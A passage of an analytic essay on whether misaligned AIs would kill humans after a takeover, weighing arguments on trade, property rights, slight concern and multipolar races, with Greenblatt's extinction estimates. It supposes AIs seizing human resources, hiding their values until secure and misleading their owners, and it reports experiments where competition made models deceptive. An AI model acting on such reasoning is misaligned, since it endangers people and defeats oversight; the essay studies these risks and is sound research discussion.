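| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

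Peace is now an equilibrium, but war is too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans should grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit. Humans would then be giving up the gains from exploiting them, so AIs could take the grant as a sign that humans meant to keep trading.

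Salib and Goldstein's figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but it could mean that no number of rounds was enough. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, trade that goes on for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, this allows each side to discount the future by about 20% a year, but with one a week the limit is about 3%. The risk that trade will end has the same effect. If humans thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance each round that the AI would become strong enough to take everything, trade would be worth only 3,000 to them, and they would do better to attack a peaceful AI straight away, as in the two-year example.

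Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, and more valuable trade would make the conditions much easier to meet. The model sets an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had already earned. An AI that kept its earnings would compare what it could seize by attacking with the value of future trade, and the amount it could seize would grow as trade made humans richer.

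Their evidence from human affairs is encouraging but limited. They cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But war would have harmed both sides in these cases, so we can learn little from them about a party that could win without losses.

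Salib and Goldstein accept that limit. Their proposal is for moderately powerful AIs, which could threaten humans but not easily defeat them. They write that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible", and that if the first candidates for rights are already that strong, "We are dead either way." They also recognize that an AI might use its wages to become that strong, so they would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and would fine them heavily for trying. An AI with property would have something to lose from a fine, unlike one that expects to be deleted anyway.

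They also suggest ways to keep an attack damaging to the AI. Humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if they were about to lose a war. Most human computing doesn't need such chips, so carrying out the threat would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Even an AI that was certain to win would then lose something by attacking, and humans could bargain for concessions worth up to that loss. However, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense could disable the system first. The model also treats all AIs as a single player, so it doesn't show whether AIs with rights would side with humans against another AI.

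### What humans would have to sell

This trade requires humans to have something that AIs want. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) responds to the common objection that people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, guarding crops or carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People can't force ants to do most of this work, and killing them would yield little except dirt and crumbs.

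Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell a colony what they want or what they would offer in return, and an ant might be unable to remember a deal for five minutes. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle won't arise. A deal wouldn't need advanced concepts either. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey outside for leaving, both sides would gain, and the people wouldn't need to put down poison.

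She concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that humans will then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. She shows that a huge power difference doesn't by itself make the weaker side useless. The honey example is less comforting, because it assumes the ants have a garden to go to. Humans who agreed to get out of the way of an AI's factories would need somewhere else to live, and the AI might want that place too.

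Comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in the early nineteenth century, gives economists a more general reason to expect trade to continue after AIs become better at everything. Suppose that an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, while a human can make 1 design or 1 meal. The AI gives up 10 designs for each meal it makes, while the human gives up only 1. If the human trades a meal to the AI for 5 designs, the human gets 5 designs instead of 1, and the AI gets a meal for 5 designs instead of 10.

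This would still be true if the AI became a million times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up 10 designs for each meal it made. The gains from trade depend on the ratio between the two jobs. If the AI learned to make 1,000 meals an hour while its speed at designs stayed the same, both sides would give up 1 design per meal and neither would gain by trading. The AI would also do better to cook the meals itself if checking the human's work and waiting for it meant giving up more than 5 designs a meal.

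A larger difficulty is that the human needs land and energy to stay alive. Suppose that in an hour the AI gains 5 designs from trade but could make 200 with that land and energy. In the inequality G + V + T + C > R, G is then 5 and R is 200. If V and T are zero, the AI does better by taking the land and energy unless C, its loss from using force, is more than 195. A decisive strategic advantage reduces C to zero.

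Ricardo's theory doesn't rule this out. It compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes each partner can refuse. A conqueror might assign a defeated people to jobs according to comparative advantage and then keep whatever they produced. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not keep horses from the glue factory once cars replaced them. Horses had never been trading partners, since they couldn't refuse to work or keep what they earned. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to about 4.5 million in 1959. It has grown since, but mainly because, as Soares said, some people like horses, which has more to do with V than with G.

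Salib and Goldstein argue that whether an AI would hire people depends on what the AI is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it won't run out of time as a human worker does. It is more likely to run short of chips or energy. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips limit it, it won't want to use them to steer repair robots, and may prefer to pay people to look after its servers. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them uses up nothing that the AI is short of. It could pay them with vaccine formulas, and might pay very well.

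The argument fails if energy is the limit, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have strong reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve the shortage, for example with fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. That might happen for a time, but an AI that keeps expanding may use the extra energy to build more chips until it runs short of energy again, or of places to release waste heat. In Ryan Greenblatt's scenario, AI industry boils the oceans, which kills humans even though power is plentiful.

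Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the example, the AI would never pay more than 10 designs for a meal, because above that price it would make its own. A human who cooks one meal an hour can therefore earn at most 10 designs an hour. If AIs would pay 200 designs an hour for the land and energy needed to feed and shelter that person, the person's wages can't cover the rent. The person could still live well by owning the land and renting out part of it. So under this view, human survival in the long run depends much less on work than on owning property and on whether anyone will enforce property rights.

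### Whether human property would be safe

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the usual hopeful argument that AIs would not bother with Earth because space is so large. Earth covers only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up that fraction of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. The same fraction of his wealth is about $77, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. In the version titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Yudkowsky adds that if there are "a bunch of superintelligences running around" and none of them cares about humans, they won't spare the sunlight either.

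He also doesn't think humans could buy the sunlight. Comparative advantage does not imply that Earth could do more with $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards, and he thinks it would be strange if Earth could. This is the energy-limited case again, with an AI that wants all the sunlight for itself.

However, Arnault also doesn't take $77 out of strangers' bank accounts. If humans own Earth's share of sunlight, they are asking the AI not to steal it rather than asking for a gift. Arnault's own values may be enough to stop him from stealing, but a billionaire with no scruples would still face police and courts that he could not defeat. The analogy therefore supports Yudkowsky only if nobody can enforce human property rights against the AI, and the defenders of trade have to say who would enforce them.

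Guive Assadi argues that AIs would trade with humans under a shared system of law out of self-interest. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, refuse work and own any kind of property a person can own, including land and shares. He distinguishes his view from that of Salib and Goldstein, who imagine AIs that still want to employ people in data centres. His argument is meant to work even if no AI ever wants to hire a human again.

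Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, describes secure property as a focal point, an obvious place for people to coordinate when many arrangements are possible. It doesn't depend on affection, shared values or a balance of force. If AIs took the wealth of humans who lived on rents and did no work, every other owner would learn that ownership was less safe than it had seemed. Barnett makes a related argument that new AIs will soon make today's AIs obsolete, so an AI that helped to rob the old and useless would set a precedent for its own treatment. He compares humans to retired people, who could not defend their savings by force and mostly don't have to.

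The more humans own, the less this protects them. Suppose that humans own 1% of all wealth and a large number of AIs own the rest in equal shares. Seizing the human share would make each AI about 1% richer. This would not be worth it for an AI if the seizure added more than one percentage point to its risk of later losing everything. If humans owned half of all wealth, the seizure would double what each AI had and would be worth a risk of up to 50%. So on Assadi's argument, humans would be safer once AIs were much richer than humans, provided that the planet humans need was not worth much more to the AIs than its price.

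AIs might also rob humans without making each other fear for their own property. A rule that protects only AI property is almost as simple as one that protects all property, and every AI could see that the rule covered it. Kokotajlo's point about the laws that colonial Europeans kept among themselves applies here too. Barnett's comparison with retired people is also weaker here, because young workers expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human.

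The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote, gives some support to both sides. It confiscated the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. The damage spread well beyond its victims, as Assadi would predict. Lenders could not recover loans from imprisoned merchants, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders. But the Inquisition carried on because it kept what it seized and others bore most of the losses. AIs that could coordinate better than the Portuguese authorities might prevent such a seizure. They might equally agree to seize human assets once and make a binding promise never to seize each other's.

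This argument depends heavily on the number of AIs. If thousands of AIs each own something and none can defeat the rest, they all have reason to worry about precedents. A few AIs that can bind themselves with treaties have less reason to worry. A single holder of a decisive strategic advantage has none, because nobody could take its property whatever precedent it set. But if that holder were a large group of AIs with separate property, it might still need the law, even with nothing to fear from humans or outside rivals.

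Secure ownership would also not be enough to keep people alive. An AI could take no human property and still heat the planet with factories on its own land. Humans would also need an effective right to sue for damage, which Salib and Goldstein want for AIs, and courts would have to be willing to stop construction even when it was worth far more to AIs than the damages they would owe. Otherwise AIs might treat compensation as an ordinary building cost, and humans would be paid for the damage but still lose the climate they need.

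## The view that slight concern would be enough

The arguments from trade and shared law require humans to have property that somebody protects. Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and the researcher Carl Shulman think humans might survive even with nothing to sell and no court to defend them. They argue that keeping people alive would take so little of a very powerful AI's resources that it would probably do so if it cared about them even slightly. In the inequality G + V + T + C > R, they can accept that G is zero and that a decisive strategic advantage reduces C to zero, because they claim R is so small that a tiny V or T would exceed it.

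People who hold this view still worry about an AI takeover. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

### What it would cost to spare humans

Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from expanding industry at full speed. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

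Losing a month matters little to an AI with a long future. Suppose an AI can use what it builds for ten billion years and values every year equally. A month is then one part in 120 billion of its future, and a year is one part in ten billion. The real loss is harder to calculate because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, but Greenblatt also puts it at probably well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use.

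The other resource requirements look even smaller. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources for security and have almost nothing to fear from humans. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of one star's output, and the Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars.

Yudkowsky agrees that keeping people alive would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that running every living human body, at 100 watts each, would take 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. But he concludes that the solar system's size has little to do with human survival, since an AI that cared about humans could spare them even in a much smaller one.

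How people lived would depend on how much the AI was willing to pay. Greenblatt distinguishes three levels, the cheapest of which keeps people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains that run as programs:

| What the AI preserves | What it can still do to Earth | Greenblatt's rough cost, as a share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth itself | Nothing that wrecks the environment | Probably under one billionth |
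| People in shelters | Boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere | Less than preserving Earth |
| People as uploads | Anything | Perhaps one trillionth, possibly less |

So an AI with extremely weak concern for humans might keep people alive without preserving Earth as they know it. If it were willing to devote a hundred-billionth of its resources to humans, it could easily keep them alive as uploads but might not protect the oceans.

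A rival AI's concern for humans could also keep them alive, even if the holder is indifferent to them. Suppose the rival controls a tenth of all resources and would spend a billionth of its share on keeping humans alive. It can offer the holder one part in ten billion of the total, about twelve times what the holder would lose from a month's delay in the illustration above. The holder would do well to accept, provided that it couldn't seize what was offered. Greenblatt also counts possible compensation from beings beyond Earth, such as aliens the AI might meet later.

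A merger between AIs might also preserve weak concern. If twenty AIs merged as equals, and one of them had been willing to give up a thousand times the resources needed to spare humans, a successor that cared a twentieth as much would still be willing to give up about fifty times what is needed.

### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is only about $100. People collectively spend far more than that on the environment, and he thinks they would also spend more on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He estimates that humans would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. Humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have a million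 times less of this concern.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from unusual circumstances that an AI would not share. Early humans traded favours, lived mostly among relatives and allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that having many separate causes makes human kindness less likely to be unusual, since other minds would have causes of their own. AI systems, for example, learn by imitating human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and more separate preferences mean more chances that one of them favours humans. He could accept a probability of slight concern as low as 50%, but not 10%.

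His argument gives some reason to doubt that the chance of lasting concern is close to zero, but it doesn't show that training will produce such concern. Experiments on present models can't settle what a far more powerful system would want.

Yudkowsky also argues that a mind with money to spare would probably not happen to spend it on humans. If Bernard Arnault gave away his $170 billion at random in amounts of $77, he could fund fewer than three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to provide for humans just because it is wealthy. But Christiano doesn't treat humans as a random item, because they would be the civilisation that created the AI and that it had dealt with from the start.

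### Greenblatt's estimate

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of the people now alive die in expectation. The second figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

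He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs have at least some small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone pays them. If they do, he puts the chance that the motive is too weak or doesn't work at around 20%. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore

**0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68**

which he rounds to 70%. He then adds a roughly 30% chance that the AIs have a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. This reduces the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, which raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Some AIs might also not want rapid expansion at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

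That 15% is the same as the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone. Greenblatt doesn't say he derived it this way, but doing so would fit his view that AIs with no such motive would kill everybody.

A weak motive gives much less protection against the other causes of death he considers. An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, especially if it is not yet powerful enough to ignore them. It might also want them dead, or want to change them so much that he counts the result as death.

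| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
| AIs that want to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people in expectation |

If these causes are independent, humanity's chance of surviving all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then 22%, slightly below Greenblatt's 25%. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the 25% and brings expected deaths to 51%. His other figures imply roughly the same 35%. Without extinction, expansion would kill about 16% of people in expectation and the takeover about 21%. Adding a few per cent for hostile AIs and removing deaths counted under more than one cause gives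 about 36%.

The parts are consistent with each other, but all of them are guesses. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. In the earlier discussion of Soares's essay, he put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it kills literally everyone at two thirds of that, or 33%. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. Changes of that size are normal for guesses based on so little evidence, and they are a reason not to read much into the difference between a 20% and a 30% chance of extinction.

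The result depends mostly on the 85%. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes would go no higher than 10–15% for the chance that AIs would care even a little. The commenter argued that training would have to go very well to give an AI genuine concern for people, and that AIs trained that well would probably not take over. A takeover would then be evidence that the training had failed. If we replace 85% with 12% and still assume that AIs with no motive to spare people would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is almost 90%.

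A takeover would be bad news about the AI's values, as the commenter says, but it would be much weaker evidence about very weak preferences than about strong ones. A person who robs a bank has shown that they care too little about the law, but they may still be unwilling to kill the cashier for an extra dollar.

### When a weak preference would fail

The 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough covers several kinds of failure. The AI might be impatient, so that it would lose much more from delay. If it valued each year 10% less than the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to get by about 0.9%. That is around a billion times the patient AI's loss in the earlier illustration. Greenblatt thinks impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover that took time and would be more willing to make a deal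 with humans.

Several AIs might also be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to slow down. An AI that paused to protect people could lose a substantial share of its resources to competitors, even though they would lose almost nothing if they all paused. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Finally, an AI might have a weak preference for human survival and never act on it. Human organisations are very bad at pursuing goals that matter extremely little to them, even when those goals need few resources, because someone still has to attend to them. A company may have no objection to saving a rare beetle on its building site but destroy it anyway because nobody is assigned to look for it. Greenblatt thinks AIs planning a huge industrial expansion might do better than human organisations, and he considers such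 neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Whether slight concern means a slight share

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI could care slightly about humans without giving them even a slight share of its resources. If peaches and apples cost the same, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, preserving Earth might require an AI to give up one galaxy out of a billion. That is a tiny share, but the AI might still prefer to use an entire galaxy for something else.

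To see the difference, suppose that an AI controls N galaxies and that sparing humans costs one of them. If it values each galaxy at 1 and human survival at v, it spares humans only if

**v > 1**

The number of galaxies doesn't appear in this condition. An AI that valued human survival at 0.01 would refuse to pay for it with a thousand galaxies or with a trillion. Now suppose that it sets aside a fixed share s of its resources for humans. It can then afford to spare them if

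**sN > 1**

If an AI has a billion galaxies, a share of one in a hundred million is ten galaxies, ten times the amount needed. The AI's vast resources help humans in this case but make no difference in the other.

Greenblatt answers that he means the second kind of caring. By a small motive he means a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large those are. He accepts that an AI might prefer humans alive but not give up a galaxy for them, and he doesn't count that preference as enough. He also accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would probably spare no one. But people often have other kinds of values. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to get one more galaxy, because they respect the wishes of those who already live there.

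This answer is consistent, but it makes the 85% a stronger claim, because the AI must either have a concern that grows with its wealth or be unwilling to harm existing people for more matter. The objector thinks such values are natural in humans but unlikely in an advanced AI, because judging gains by their share rather than their size would lead it to worse decisions in many other areas. Greenblatt doesn't think intelligence requires every preference to grow in proportion to resources. Human altruism gives his view some support, although no human has had to give up a galaxy's resources to spare a village.

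### Caring in exactly the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that slight concern is a narrow target, because an AI must care about people in precisely the right way to give them anything worth having. In their view, an AI that had all human values at a low weight might look after people once it had satisfied its other goals, but one that had a few values resembling human ones might have no use for people at all.

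They argue that one missing value can spoil a future that contains all the others, so they don't think alignment is a single scale on which an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is 95% good. For example, an AI that learned every human value except the liking for novelty might repeat the same excellent day forever. They don't expect this particular outcome, since engineers who could get that close could probably get the rest right.

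An AI's preferences would also affect one another. Humans who like nature might still want to remove parasites that eat animals alive, and with enough power they would probably change the natural world a great deal. An AI that liked humans might change them too. Soares told Christiano that he thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as letting people live.

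Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could interpret the phrase in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares give these examples, among others, and stress that they are not predictions:

- It grants every wish without safeguards, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for that.
- It satisfies people's spite and desire for revenge as readily as their love.
- It governs by the values of the 2020s for ever, however much people come to dislike them.
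- It counts almost all living things equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It uploads everyone and leaves them alone, and the first to master their new environment become permanent dictators.

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much rarer than it is. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, most people would stop and try something else. An AI could talk to humans, so it wouldn't have to guess whether they wanted to be edited or replaced. It wouldn't need a full theory of human values to learn that people don't want to die. Soares replied that the danger is more gradual. People might agree to each change and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, because they were given great power before they were wise enough to use it.

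The list of bad interpretations supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the future would be bad better than their claim that humans would go extinct. In several of the examples people are alive, at least for a time, though often miserable or changed. Soares partly accepted this point in his exchange with Christiano, and the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them.

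Wei Dai, who also proposed the argument about merging AIs, thinks survival of this sort might be worse than death. If a trillionth of an AI's preferences could favour protecting the weak, he asks, why couldn't another trillionth favour watching enemies suffer or having power over others? If keeping humans alive takes few resources, mistreating them does too. Christiano agrees that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want, and his 50% includes deaths from that cause. But he thinks AI training gives much less reason for spite to develop than human evolution did. Both are guessing about what training would produce.

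### Survival and control of the future

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions: whether the people now alive would die, and who would control the long-run future. If an AI spent a billionth of its resources on humans, everyone alive today might have a long and comfortable life, while the AI decided what happened to everything else it could reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares care mainly about losing the rest of the universe. They say confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if everyone in it were happy. Soares admits he hasn't thought much about whether humans would end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or dead, because it matters so little to him by comparison. Greenblatt and Christiano also think losing control would be very bad, and Greenblatt expects it to make the future much less good even if nobody dies.

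Shulman thinks the distinction matters because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares a warning of almost certain death to a climate activist's claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. People might act on such a claim because they misunderstood what was likely to happen to them. Soares denies that the warning is misleading, since he does expect people to die in the ordinary sense of the word. He also suspects that most people would care more about the distant future if they thought about it longer.

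The word "die" is also ambiguous. If an AI destroyed everyone's bodies but kept copies of their brains, Soares thinks most people would call that death. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person agreed to it or would agree after reflection. Two people could therefore predict the same events but give very different chances of extinction.

Christiano and Dai also disagree about how to describe the risk to the public. Christiano thinks a 50% chance of death is a more reasonable estimate than 95% and practically as alarming. Dai worries that people will imagine the other 50% as a small utopia, and might then prefer the gamble to a long pause in AI development during which they would probably die of old age.

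## The view that more rivals make human deaths more likely

An AI that cares slightly about humans would protect them only while it had to give up very little to do so, and rivalry with other AIs could mean giving up much more. That is why Paul Christiano, who defends the argument from slight concern, worries so much about conflict between AIs after a takeover. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that AIs at war might have to build as fast as they could, or take what humans use, to avoid losing.

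### What a pause costs in a race

Suppose two equally strong AIs are covering the solar system with industry, each keeps whatever it claims first, and each doubles in size every month. To keep Earth habitable, they would have to pause for a month. If both pause, each still ends up with half of everything and loses only one part in 120 billion of its future to the delay, as before. If only one pauses, its rival is twice as large by the time the first AI resumes, and stays twice as large until everything is claimed. The AI that paused then ends up with a third of everything instead of half, which is a loss of a third of its share.

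In the inequality G + V + T + C > R, this loss is part of R, the gain from taking what humans use. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would pause if its rival did too, because V would be 120 times R. If it had to pause alone, R would be more than 300 million times V. Pausing alone would also achieve nothing, because the rival would keep building and wreck the planet anyway.

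The speed of growth affects the size of the loss:

| Time for industry to double | Final share of an AI that pauses alone for a month | How much of its half it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 48.6% | 3% |
| A month | 33.3% | 33% |
| A week | 4.7% | 91% |

Even with the slowest growth here, an AI that pauses alone loses over three billion times as much as it would if its rival paused too. Pausing alone is worse with more competitors. If twenty equal AIs double every month, one that pauses alone for a month drops from 5% of the total to 2.6%. To keep its share, it needs all nineteen rivals to pause with it, rather than just one when there are two AIs.

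Humans could also die in a war between AIs that were trying to serve them. Andrew Critch describes such a case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the outcome is the same because the faulty system misinforms them and they have orders to retaliate. One reader doubted that governments would give so much control to systems so bad at foreseeing disaster. Another replied that leaders might trust an AI with war because it had done well at everything else.

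### Losing ground slowly

A race doesn't have to involve war or even hostility. In Critch's "production web" story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other because they negotiate faster than people. They replace their workers with machines and give the workers generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims differ from their own, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

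Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up. Some governments demand detailed reports from the companies, then relax their rules when business moves to more lenient countries. Every version ends the same way, and Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one company's AI might not prevent that ending, because a competitor would take its place. He wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each AI.

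Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AIs did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, as governments with large oil revenues do now. It could also replace police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with AIs. Firms and states that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't.

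Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps by owning shares, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. This could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and each follows its instructions. Lost influence would lead to deaths only if AI industry kept expanding into the resources people need. A small, rich human population with secure title to its land might lose all say over the economy and still live comfortably.

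Christiano objected that competition alone doesn't explain why the companies in Critch's story stop serving their shareholders. A company whose AI did what its owners wanted could build and invest as efficiently as any other, then use the proceeds however the owners wished. If oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity. So the story seems to work only if the AIs are already misaligned.

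Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, an automated chief executive first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone, even after it warns them that they will like some of those decisions less. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight, but none will risk stopping alone. Christiano was unpersuaded. He considers an AI that keeps its owners content while knowing that its actions will kill them a central example of misalignment. Carl Shulman added that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and already regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, these governments would hear about the danger and could force a slowdown.

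These replies greatly weaken the story if the AIs obey their owners and keep them informed. They weaken it much less if the AIs mislead their owners or have escaped them, because no government could then impose the slowdown. In the same discussion, Critch put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% or more from a race between two or more cultures, and at 3% or less from a takeover by a single agent.

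The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are also implausible because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who see themselves losing jobs and influence to organise, strike, vote and perhaps fight, any of which could slow or reverse the process. He doesn't predict a safe outcome, since he thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping politics and public opinion, and AI police to make protest less effective. The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal, because a strike has little force once nobody needs the workers.

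### Whether competition would wear away concern

Besides making the AIs' values harder to act on, competition might change the values themselves. One participant in an online discussion of whether AIs would be slightly kind made an evolutionary argument for this. AIs will build other AIs, and some will be better at seizing resources and making successors that do the same. After many generations, the successors of those AIs will own most things. Concern for humans doesn't help an AI spread, so tiny amounts of it are especially likely to disappear.

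Christiano replies that the selection pressure against a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy is trivial. A simple calculation supports him. It assumes that two AIs start out equal and that each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. If one reinvests everything until it is a trillion trillion times larger than it began, and the other spends a billionth of its income on humans, the second ends up smaller by about one part in 18 million. Evolution could hardly act on a difference that small. An AI that spent a tenth of its income on humans would finish with only 0.4% as much as its rival, so on this model competition selects strongly only against AIs that spend a substantial share of their income on humans.

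But the billionth is an average over a very long future. While all industry is still on Earth, keeping the planet habitable could greatly slow an AI's growth. Critch agrees with Christiano that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he thinks AIs that ignore human values gain a significant advantage early on. Christiano concedes that an AI trained enough in situations where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually lose it.

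A patient AI could avoid the handicap by hiding its concern. It would compete as ruthlessly as the others until its position was secure, and only then act on that concern. Humans might die during the race even though the AI's values survived it. An AI with enough foresight might at least store them as uploads to run later.

In experiments, competition has made current AI systems behave worse when bad behaviour was rewarded. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became modestly better at this but disproportionately more deceptive, even when explicitly told to stay truthful. Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had AI agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went. Honest bidding was still viable, but the agents increasingly misrepresented their abilities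 because deceptive strategies carried over better from one task to another. The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) received no feedback and no explanation of how their pay worked. In one version of the market, they still came to use fewer tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) and became less accurate.

In the first two experiments, the agents lost sales or contracts by being honest, so the results are evidence about values that take a noticeable sacrifice to keep. Christiano's claim is about values that require almost no sacrifice, and none of these experiments tests it. The experiments are more relevant to the early stage that worries Critch.

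### How a race could end

Nate Soares expects fights over resources to be short because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage easily enough to end them quickly. He told Christiano that they probably disagree about how hard gaining that advantage is. A winner with no competitors can pause for a month without losing any of its share of the resources. That removes the reason for killing people that Christiano worries about most, but Soares is no more hopeful, because he expects the winner to care too little about humans to pause at all. Even a short race could do lasting damage if it involved weapons that kill people quickly.

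AIs that can make binding agreements could end a race without anyone winning it. If two AIs can each be sure that the other will pause, R falls from a third of an AI's share back to one part in 120 billion, and a faint preference for human survival is again enough. Yudkowsky expects AIs to use such deals to leave humans out, but the deals could also save humans from being killed as a side effect of a race. This would require the AIs to want humans to survive, since two indifferent AIs could agree to avoid a ruinous war and still have no reason to slow down for humans.

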